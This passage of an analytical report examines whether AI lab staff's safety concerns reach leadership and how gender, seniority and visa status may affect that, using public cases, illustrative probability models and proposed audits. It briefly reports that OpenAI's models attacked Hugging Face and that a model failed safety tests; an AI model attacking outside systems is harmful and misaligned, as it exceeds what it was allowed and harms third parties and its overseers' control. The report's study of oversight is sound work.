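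### How work at a lab differs

The labs also differ from the credit unions, hospitals and airlines in the earlier studies in ways that could widen or narrow gaps between groups.

Raising safety problems is part of many lab employees' jobs. An evaluator who reports a failed test is doing their job, which should make speaking up less awkward, especially for those who find it hardest. This applies less to a recruiter or sales engineer who notices a problem, since colleagues may think safety is none of their business. Still, a similar duty in hospitals and cockpits hasn't closed the gap between senior and junior staff in speaking up.

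Much of the debate at labs probably takes place in writing, which gives employees who speak English as a second language more time to compose what they say. But chat leaves a permanent record of who objected, which may discourage people who fear reprisals. The study of meetings by Kreamer and colleagues gives little reason to expect that writing alone will lead people who feel unsafe to raise concerns.

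Employees with scarce skills are much better protected than others because a lab that needs them has a strong reason not to drive them away. If women and some ethnic minorities more often hold roles that are easier to fill, competition for talent will widen the gap in protection between them and their most sought-after colleagues.

Equity could have the opposite effect. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts. The engineer in the earlier example had to be 50% sure that a test was broken before speaking up. If dismissal also cost the engineer equity worth 80 on the same scale, they would have to be 77% sure. With 43% less equity, the same percentage as the gap in mean bonus and equity pay between women and men at Google UK, they would have to be only 65% sure,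 so a woman might speak up sooner than a man. But a smaller sum can matter more to someone with few savings or a family to support. Equity also gives all employees a reason to want a profitable release to go ahead on time.

Contracts mostly restrict what employees can tell the public. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it uses non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise the company, only in specific cases where both sides agree not to criticise each other. Anthropic said its agreements contain no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns, and Google DeepMind said its clauses limit only public disclosure. None of these terms should stop a concern from reaching leadership directly, but a manager may have less reason to listen to an employee who can't credibly threaten to go public.

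Secrecy makes it harder for employees to find support before they raise a concern. A researcher who has seen worrying results from an unreleased model may know only a few colleagues who are allowed to discuss it, which also makes it more likely that nobody can confirm the warning. U4 found that friends and family particularly influence women's decisions to report corruption. A lab employee can't tell friends or family the details, and according to LawAI, SB 53 does not protect relatives from retaliation. In the San Francisco Bay Area, couples often both work in AI, so an employee who reports a concern may also put a partner's career at risk.

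Release deadlines probably widen differences in whose concerns reach leadership, because evidence takes time to gather. If a manager will take a man's word but needs a log to believe a woman, she may be able to produce the log within a week, but not before a launch the next morning. Formal channels are too slow to help in such cases. Under SB 53, a report could take almost three months to reach directors, and the lab might release the model in the meantime.

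## Recorded cases at AI companies

In most of the well-documented cases at AI companies, the concern reached leadership, and the employees objected to what leaders did next. These cases can't be used to estimate how often concerns get through, because journalists seldom hear about those that nobody voices or that a manager quietly drops. The people involved made gender and race an explicit part of the dispute in two of the best-known cases, the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google.

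### Overruled at OpenAI

In the clearest example of leaders hearing a concern and overruling it, two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring during tests. The evidence is fairly strong because New York Times reporters saw messages in which the employees raised the problem, but the claim that no new security measures followed comes from the employees themselves.

Executives may have doubted the warning, or they may have believed it and accepted the risk. In Business Standard's account, they replied about the release schedule and didn't dispute that monitoring was poor, which fits the second explanation better. If they did accept the risk, a more senior or more trusted employee might have received the same answer.

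Independent security researchers also told the reporters that they had found bugs exposing OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. Those reports may not have reached the executives.

OpenAI staff raised other security concerns with top leaders and the board for years, beginning before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on five people and reprinted by AsiaOne. The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain sensitive information. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

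OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls, and has recently acted on the risks it identified. One source said that in August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face by then, and that incident may have prompted the change when years of warnings had not. How a concern is classified also depends heavily on the date, since these warnings would have counted as overruled in 2023, but leadership had acted on at least some of them by late 2026.

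In October, US federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. After an arrest like this, foreign-born staff who have done nothing wrong may worry about looking suspicious if they probe a security flaw or ask to see restricted documents. That worry could make them less likely than other employees to raise concerns, though no evidence has emerged that this has happened at OpenAI.

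### Resigning in protest

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models.

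News reports of the resignation don't describe how Robinson raised these concerns inside the company, so it is unclear whether executives overruled him or never heard his full argument. Criticism like his is also hard to pass up a hierarchy, because it concerns the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and no test result can prove that a company is moving too fast.

OpenAI stopped a launch that same week, after a version of its Astra model failed the company's own safety tests. Leaders may find it easier to act on a failed test than on a colleague's judgement that everyone is moving too fast. If so, the employee's standing probably matters more when a warning rests on judgement, because executives have little other evidence to consider.

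High standing in a company doesn't always ensure that leadership acts on safety concerns. Jan Leike led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, so he had access to leadership. Yet when Leike left in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, according to PBS (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible.

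If Coxon is right about Anthropic, its leaders already know the main argument against what they are doing, so hearing more equally from different groups of staff would do little to change the decision to race. It could still help them learn about narrower problems, such as a broken test or a model that gives worse answers in Hindi.

### The rift reported in November 2026

According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates told the news site Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

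General concern about safety has reached company leaders. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and Sam Altman has promoted a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. Anthropic told Mills that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and cited a delay in training a recent model. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

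The employees also disagree with each other. Some think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There has also been debate about whether to keep the strongest models for internal use, and Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Leaders can't follow all of this advice, so they will overrule some employees however fairly they listen. The number of overruled concerns is therefore a poor measure of how well a lab treats the people who raise them.

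Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't distinguish those who had told an executive about their concerns from those who had told only a journalist. Researchers would describe employees who told only a journalist as silent, however many people read the article.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. Instead of reporting one dangerous model, they objected to the obstacles facing anyone who wanted to report one. They asked companies to:

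- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- create an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

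Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reports that this put about $2 million of his vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, at risk. It also cites a claim that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would release people from the agreements, but AIWI counts only five people whose release is public.

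These agreements limited what outsiders could later learn about failed warnings, though they didn't forbid anyone to warn a manager. Kokotajlo's objections are well known partly because he was willing to risk most of his family's wealth. An equally worried colleague with a sick parent or large debts might have signed, so the public record depends on who could afford not to.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

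Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics research team. In late 2020, Gebru and several co-authors, including Mitchell, submitted a paper to a conference on the risks of large language models, such as the biases they learn from training data and the energy needed to train them. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She left in early December. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

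According to AIWI, Gebru's manager had approved the paper before executives blocked its publication. If so, the manager did the two things that depend on a manager, which are taking a concern seriously and passing it upward. A lab that looked for bias only among its middle managers would have missed whatever went wrong.

AIWI describes the episode as an attempt by senior management to suppress research on AI risks. It did not ask the companies in its case studies to confirm the accounts. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI work, gave a different explanation in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that reviewers found it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that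 Google tell her the names of everyone consulted in the review. He wrote that Google did not meet the conditions and accepted her decision to leave.

Some colleagues disputed that Google normally applied its rules this way. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at the company, said publicly that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. If Google enforced a rule against Gebru that it didn't enforce against others, this could be evidence of discrimination. It could also mean that executives examined her paper more closely because it criticised a technology important to Google's business, and one researcher's experience of review isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

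Gebru herself raised gender and race. Shortly before she left, she wrote to an internal group for women and their allies that people who advocated for under-represented staff made their own lives worse, and that colleagues should stop writing documents about diversity because the documents changed nothing. This resembles what researchers call resigned silence, except that Gebru announced it. She later described large technology companies as institutionally racist. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also treated her identity as relevant, writing in a memo to staff that the company had to accept responsibility for the unhappy departure of a prominent Black female leader.

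Whether race or gender affected the outcome depends on what Google would have done if a white man had submitted the same paper, set the same conditions and sent a similar email. A Google vice-president cited the email to the women's group as a reason for ending Gebru's employment immediately, saying it was inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager. But a white man might never have had reason to write that email, so a comparison that assumes he did could miss part of the effect of race or gender.

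Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, about a month after locking her out of her account. Press reports said she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's treatment.

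Both women's concerns reached leadership. Their cases are evidence that two people who studied AI's harms believed their company treated those who raised such problems unequally. Whether or not the belief was correct, other employees who shared it would have had a reason to stay quiet.

### Collecting evidence as a firing offence

A similar dispute followed when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the three violated its policies on sensitive information more than once. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust".

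Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

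The three also sent OpenAI's safety leadership a letter urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do. A research leader replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns. Their concerns therefore reached leadership, although the company fired them. Outsiders can't tell whether the firings were retaliation, but Wang and her colleagues warned that remaining staff had already concluded they were.

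In both this dispute and Mitchell's, the company objected to how employees had handled information rather than to what they believed. This could be a particular problem for women. The *Reject or Protect* experiments suggest that managers discount a woman's unsupported word more than a man's. If so, a woman has good reason to collect logs, messages or an outside opinion before she speaks, and each of these can expose her to an accusation of mishandling information, a risk that is lower for a man whose word is accepted without them.

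The companies have legitimate secrets, and the OpenAI staff who complained about lax security wanted tighter controls on who could see what. These would make it harder to steal a model, but also harder for a worried employee to prove that something is wrong. A lab could ease this conflict by letting employees tell an authorised investigator which records to examine, so that nobody has to copy them to support a concern.

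### What the public record leaves out

Researchers can't use public cases to measure how gender or ethnicity affects which concerns reach leadership, because most involve a concern that an employee raised, the company didn't resolve to the employee's satisfaction, and someone then made public.

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases at AI and other technology companies for its collection and published 22, of which 6 involve named people and 16 anonymous ones. In all six named cases, the person tried internal channels first, and the company later changed something. The collection does not show that speaking up always works, because someone who raised a concern, achieved nothing and stayed in the job would be unlikely to appear in it.

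The collection is also a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five, but this could be because they behaved worse, because journalists watched them more closely or because their staff were more willing to talk. The anonymous cases can't be used to compare groups of employees either. AIWI finds that anonymous disclosure is far outpacing named disclosure, so the public record may become even less useful for comparing them.

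Rank affects who appears under their own name. Robinson, Leike, Gebru and Mitchell all led teams or major areas of work, which made their departures news. Junior workers more often appear as an unnamed group. For example, AIWI describes more than 30 current and former xAI data labellers who reported that the company's Grok model had produced sexual abuse material involving children. If women or ethnic minorities are more often junior at a lab, fewer of them will become well known for objecting, even if they raise just as many concerns.

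Visa holders are probably missing from the recorded cases because resigning is one of the most common ways to make an objection public, and people whose right to stay in the country depends on their job give up much more by resigning. A lack of visa holders among those who resign in protest would therefore be weak evidence of how many have concerns or whether their managers listen.

### An invented example

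The make-up of public objectors can reveal little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lab employs 750 men and 250 women, and six men and four women publicly object to how it handled a safety problem. Women are then 25% of the staff but 40% of the objectors, and are twice as likely as men to have objected.

For people who try internal channels first, the probability of a public objection is

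```
P(public objection | g) = h(g) × s(g) × f(g) × d(g)
```

Here *h* and *s* are, as before, the probabilities of holding a concern and of raising it internally. The new terms are *f*, the probability that the company's response fails to settle the concern, and *d*, the probability that the person then goes public. Doubling any one of the four for women would produce the same ten objectors:

| Invented case | *h* | *s* | *f* | *d* | Go public | Share of concerns settled internally |
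|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 40% | 40% | 25% | 0.8% | 24% |
| Women hold more concerns | 40% | 40% | 40% | 25% | 1.6% | 24% |
| Women speak more readily | 20% | 80% | 40% | 25% | 1.6% | 48% |
| Internal channels fail women more often | 20% | 40% | 80% | 25% | 1.6% | 8% |
| Women go public more readily | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 1.6% | 24% |

A lab should care most about the last column, but the public record doesn't determine it. A record of four women and six men is consistent with a lab that settles women's concerns twice as often as men's, equally often, or a third as often. Several of these probabilities could differ at once.

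Equal rates of going public can also mislead. If women at this lab raised only 20% of their concerns and the company failed to settle 80% of those, 0.8% of women would go public, the same as men. Women would be 25% of public objectors, matching their share of the staff. Yet the lab would settle 4% of the concerns women had, compared with 24% of those men had. Because women raised so few of their concerns, the public cases would not show how badly the channels worked for them.

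Chance makes small numbers even harder to interpret. Even if women and men were equally likely to go public, a group of ten objectors would include at least four women about 22% of the time.

A larger sample would reduce the role of chance but wouldn't solve the other problems. NPR reports that in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than resigning or emailing an executive alone, so the signatories are probably more typical of worried staff than the people in famous cases. But a signature only shows that someone agreed with one general proposal. It doesn't show whether they had already warned a manager about a particular model, or whether the manager passed that warning on.

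## How large the effect on leadership's view could be

If managers discount some employees' concerns, leadership hears fewer warnings, but the mix of topics it hears about may hardly change. The results below are illustrations using numbers from other settings, not estimates for any lab.

### Opposite differences can cancel

A concern's chance of reaching leadership is *h* × *s* × *c* × *u*, the probabilities that someone holds it (*h*), voices it (*s*), gets credit for it from a manager (*c*) and has it passed up to leadership (*u*). The survey of US federal employees in *Reject or Protect* provides rough figures for *s* and, if corrective action is used as a proxy, for *c* × *u*. Among employees who encountered abuse at work, 57% of women and 50% of men reported it, and employers acted on 23% of women's reports and 27% of men's.

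```
Women: 0.57 × 0.23 = 13.1%
Men:   0.50 × 0.27 = 13.5%
```

The end results are almost equal, but women made about 4.3 reports for each one that led to action, compared with 3.7 for men. If employers had acted on women's reports as often as on men's, the figure for women would have been 15.4%.

The near-perfect balance depends partly on the figures used. The unadjusted action rates, roughly 28% and 34%, give 16% for women and 17% for men. Women in the survey were also more likely to say they had experienced mistreatment, so *h* was higher for them, and the number of cases per employee could be higher for women.

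Employers also acted in 10% of the cases that nobody reported. Something similar could happen at a lab if an executive reads the test logs and finds a flaw that an evaluator had noticed but not reported.

### The mix of concerns

Suppose a lab's staff resembled the AI researchers surveyed by O’Donovan and colleagues, of whom 18% were women and 81% men. Bias was the main worry of 8% of the women and 4% of the men. Suppose also that each employee raises one concern, about their main worry, and that women's concerns get through at *r* times the rate of men's. The share of arriving concerns that are about bias is then

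```
(0.18 × r × 0.08 + 0.81 × 0.04) / (0.18 × r + 0.81)
```

With no discount, *r* is 1 and the share is 0.0468 / 0.99, or 4.7%. The federal action rates suggest that *r* is 23/27, or about 0.85, with a single discount. If managers at three levels each apply that discount, *r* is (23/27)³, or about 0.62.

| Illustrative lab | *r* | Women's share of arriving concerns | Share about bias |
|---|---|---|---|
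| 18% women, no discount | 1 | 18% | 4.7% |
| 18% women, discount at one level | 0.85 | 16% | 4.6% |
| 18% women, discount at three levels | 0.62 | 12% | 4.5% |
| Equal numbers, no discount | 1 | 50% | 6.0% |
| Equal numbers, discount at three levels | 0.62 | 38% | 5.5% |

Applying the discount at three levels cuts women's share of what leadership hears by a third, but the share about bias falls by only a quarter of a percentage point. Using rounded inputs introduces an error of about the same size, since they give 4.7% for bias among all respondents, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 4.5%.

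The change is small because most of the concerns about bias come from men. Each man is half as likely as each woman to put bias first, but there are more than four times as many men. Even if none of the women's concerns reached leadership, 4.0% of the concerns it heard would still be about bias.

For any subject, the change in its share of the concerns that reach leadership equals the gap between women and men in how often they raise it, multiplied by the change in women's share of those concerns. For bias, the gap is 4 points and women's share changes by 6 points, so bias's share changes by about 0.2 points. If women and men were equally likely to worry most about existential risk, discounting women's concerns would not change its share. Even a gap of 27 points, as large as the one in optimism between male and female experts in the Pew survey, would change it by only 1.6 points.

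### Hiring and listening

In this illustration, hiring more women changes the mix of concerns that reach leadership much more than ending the discount does. Ending a three-level discount raises the share of concerns about bias from 4.5% to 4.7%, and employing equal numbers of women and men then raises it to 6.0%. The discount lowers the share by about half a percentage point at a lab with equal numbers, twice as much as at a lab with few women, because it applies to more of the staff.

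But the mix is a poor measure of what leadership loses, because executives need a representative sample of worries less than they need to hear about each serious problem at least once. The three-level discount removes 7% of all the concerns that would otherwise reach leadership and 12% of those about bias. Ending it would therefore bring in 13% more warnings about bias without hiring anyone. Equal hiring at a lab of the same size would add another 27%.

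Hiring more women is also an indirect way to hear about bias. The calculation assumes that the new employees would share the worries of the women in the survey, most of whom worked at universities. A lab that recruited female security engineers might hear mostly about security. If the original lab instead assigned 2% of its staff to look for biased outputs, and that became their main concern, the share of concerns about bias would rise to 6.6%, whatever their gender. Labs have other good reasons to hire fairly, but one that wants to know about a particular danger should probably start by assigning someone to look for it.

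### Whether the discount repeats at every level

The assumption that three managers in turn apply the same discount needs some support. In *Insidious Nonetheless*, Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021) simulated promotions at a company with eight levels, where projects succeeded or failed at random and women and men were equally able. They then added six kinds of bias, such as giving women less credit for a success. On average, men gained only about 3% more credit than women for successful projects, but they came to dominate the upper levels. The biases that operated most often had the largest effects, even though each instance was small.

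A bias has many more chances to operate over a career than on a single concern, which may pass through three people in a few weeks. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the older simulation on which Du and colleagues built theirs. They found that it produced a large male advantage only after decades of typical promotion cycles, and only if the gap in ratings stayed constant throughout.

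The discount may also shrink as the warning moves up. A manager who passes on a woman's warning vouches for it, and the next person may treat it as the manager's concern. In that case *r* would be closer to 0.85 than to 0.62. But *r* could be lower than 0.62 if each manager's summary left out some of the evidence, making the warning look weaker at every level.

The size of the effect also depends on how managers screen out concerns. Meldgin and colleagues found that bias had less effect when departures from the company depended more on performance. By analogy, bias in first impressions should do less damage if managers drop concerns mainly because a test has proved those concerns wrong than if they drop them on instinct.

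### Larger discounts

The federal figures come from complaints of abuse, so managers at a lab might discount women's technical warnings by more or less. The table below keeps the staff at 18% women and applies other discounts at each of three levels.

| Women's rate at each level, relative to men's | After three levels | Share about bias | Warnings about bias lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.62 | 4.5% | 12% |
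| 0.70 | 0.34 | 4.3% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 4.1% | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.0% | 31% |

Leaders who looked only at the range of subjects that reached them would struggle to notice even the worst of these cases. If the company ignored every woman who worked there, concerns about bias would still come up regularly.

A discount on junior staff's concerns could affect leadership's view more than a discount on women's concerns, because most employees are junior. In the Malaysian hospital study, staff without managerial roles were 0.72 times as likely as managers to speak up frequently, which is a larger gap than the one used here for gender (0.85).

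### A problem that only one person has noticed

These averages say little about a rare concern. Suppose that each man who holds a concern has a 13.5% chance of getting it to leadership, as in the federal figures, and that a woman who speaks up as often faces the three-level discount, so her chance is 8.3%. If *k* people with the same chance *q* hold the concern and act independently, the chance that leadership hears of it is

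```
1 − (1 − q)^k
```

If 16 men and 4 women have noticed the same flaw, the discount lowers the chance that leadership hears about it from 94.5% to 93.1%. If only one woman has noticed it, the discount lowers that chance by more than a third, from 13.5% to 8.3%. Real colleagues do not act independently, since one may assume that another has already spoken, or several may go to the same sceptical manager. Each additional person who notices the flaw therefore raises the chance by less than the formula implies, but a concern held by only one person is still the most easily lost.

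Such concerns are at a disadvantage no matter who holds them. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. In some groups of four, each member read only two of the best candidate's good points, though together they had all eight. Those groups could have found the best candidate by combining what they knew, but they tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred beforehand.

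Stasser and Titus argue that people are more likely to mention a fact if several of them know it and if it supports what they already prefer. A lone evaluator at a release meeting has both problems, because nobody else has seen the worrying result and most people in the room want to release the model. The students in their study made a judgement with no provably right answer, so the finding is probably more relevant to a forecast about a model's behaviour than to a missing test.

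### Discounts that depend on evidence

In the *Reject or Protect* experiments, women's reports received lower ratings than men's only when nothing else supported them. If the average discount is 15%, the discount for unsupported reports could therefore be larger.

Suppose that 70% of reports have no support, as in the pilot study for those experiments, and that employers act on 45% of the rest, regardless of whether a man or a woman made them. To match the overall rates of 27% and 23%, employers must then act on 19.3% of men's unsupported reports and 13.6% of women's. The ratio for unsupported reports is therefore 0.70 instead of 0.85, and after three levels it is 0.35. The 45% is invented, but any figure above the average would also put the ratio below 0.85.

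This could reverse the result for the mix of concerns. A team can test for bias fairly easily, so concerns about bias might always arrive with evidence and face no discount, while all other concerns lack evidence and face the larger discount. If so, at the lab with 18% women, bias would rise from 4.7% to 5.3% of the concerns leadership hears, because leadership would hear less from women about everything else. If women and men worried equally about losing control of a model, leadership would hear 12% fewer warnings about it.

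An executive who sees many well-documented reports from women about bias might conclude that the company listens to women, even though it could be discarding most of their warnings about dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate.

### How many reports a study would need

A lab could replace these borrowed numbers with its own, but ordinary records would take a long time to reveal a gap of four percentage points. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions. For a study with 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not, each group needs

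```
n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75)
     + 0.842 × √(0.27 × 0.73 + 0.23 × 0.77)]² / (0.27 − 0.23)²
  ≈ 1,840 reports
```

Here 0.25 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The federal survey had only about 1,230 reports per group, so it would have roughly a 63% chance of detecting a gap this small.

Few companies receive that many reports. According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), the median organisation using the company's reporting software received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate, a lab of 5,000 people, 18% of them women, would receive about 83 reports a year, including 15 from women. The larger number of reports from men would reduce the number needed from women to about 1,100, but collecting those would still take 75 years. Most would also be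 about ordinary workplace matters rather than AI.

The simplest remedy is to count informal concerns as well as formal reports. NAVEX found that organisations recording concerns from every source, including conversations and emails, logged a median of 2.36 concerns per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 at those that tracked only their hotline and web form. If the same lab logged 2,000 technical concerns a year from launch reviews and team meetings, it would have enough concerns from women in about three years.

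Studying unsupported reports, where the gap should be widest, would also help. Detecting the difference between 19.3% and 13.6% among them would take about 660 reports per group.

### Experiments with lab managers

Randomised vignettes are the quickest way to find out whether managers treat identical concerns differently depending on who raises them. A lab would give its managers several short written concerns, each randomly assigned a woman's or a man's name, and ask how urgently they would escalate each one. The names could also vary by apparent ethnicity, and some versions could include a test log.

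The first *Reject or Protect* experiment found a gap of 0.27 on a five-point scale for unsupported reports. A lab would need about 150 ratings of each version to detect a gap that size, based on the primer's formula for comparing averages, and 75 managers could provide them by rating four concerns each. Testing whether a log closes the gap would take about 300 ratings for each of the four combinations of gender and evidence, so several labs might have to take part. The code-review experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers each judged four pieces of code suggests that this is practical.

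Managers who guess the study's purpose may be unusually fair. A lab could reduce this problem by varying other details, such as the team and the type of model, so that the name doesn't stand out. Another problem is that rating an imaginary concern doesn't delay a real release. The lab could make this less serious by asking managers to choose which three of ten concerns deserve an engineer's time that week, since they would have to pass over the other seven. *Reject or Protect* also recommends studying whether the gender of the person receiving a report matters, which a lab could do with the same data if enough of its managers were women.

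### Audits with names removed

An audit examines what managers did with real concerns, rather than what they say they would do in a vignette. It could compare how often managers forwarded women's and men's concerns to leadership, although a lower rate for women could mean that their concerns were less serious. It could also compare how often the forwarded concerns proved right. If women's forwarded concerns proved right more often than men's, managers may have been demanding stronger evidence from women.

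The second comparison can also mislead. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, describe a bank that lends to anyone at least 50% likely to repay. In their example, 71% of borrowers in one group repay, compared with 64% in the other, only because the first group includes more very safe applicants. The bank applies the same standard to both groups but seems to hold the first to a higher one. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem produces misleading results in practice.

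Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the two comparisons must give the right answer under a condition that held approximately in their data on lending, education and criminal justice. So if managers forward women's concerns less often than men's, and the women's concerns they do forward prove right more often, managers are holding women to a higher standard. If the comparisons disagree, the audit is inconclusive.

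The condition is likely to hold when good and bad concerns are about equally hard to tell apart in both groups. It could fail at a lab if more of the women's concerns were about bias, because a quick test might clearly show whether those were right. The audit could then find a double standard where none existed. Comparing the two groups separately on bias concerns and on security concerns would reduce this risk.

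Outside reviewers also have to decide which concerns were right, and if they trust women less, their judgments could hide the bias they are looking for. The lab should therefore remove names and other clues to identity from the files before reviewers see them. For forecasts that nobody can check yet, reviewers could judge whether the argument deserved an executive's attention, though this would not show whether the forecast was true.

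Auditors should also compare women's named reports with men's named reports. NAVEX found that the median organisation substantiated 50% of its named reports and 34% of its anonymous ones. If those rates applied to both women and men, but women sent 70% of their reports anonymously and men sent 50%, investigators would substantiate 39% of women's reports and 42% of men's even if they treated everyone the same.

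### Pooling data across labs

An audit at one lab would probably have too few reports, so several labs could send records to an independent body. Each record would need to include the type of concern, the evidence attached, the highest level the concern reached and what happened next. Employees could give their gender, ethnicity and visa status directly to that body, so managers would never see the answers. NAVEX's database, with 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations, shows that companies will share reporting data when the companies stay anonymous.

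Because there are only a handful of labs, members of small groups would still be easy to identify. The independent body would have to combine those groups or withhold their results, so it might have little to publish about the groups with the least evidence.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports it reviews from covered employees at AI developers. The law requires the summary to be anonymised but does not require a breakdown by gender, ethnicity or immigration status.

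To estimate *h* and *s*, the labs would also need to survey staff about concerns they never raised, in the way an embedded assessor could. If the survey asked about specific recent releases, researchers could compare the answers with the log of concerns for the same models to see which problems employees had noticed but never mentioned.
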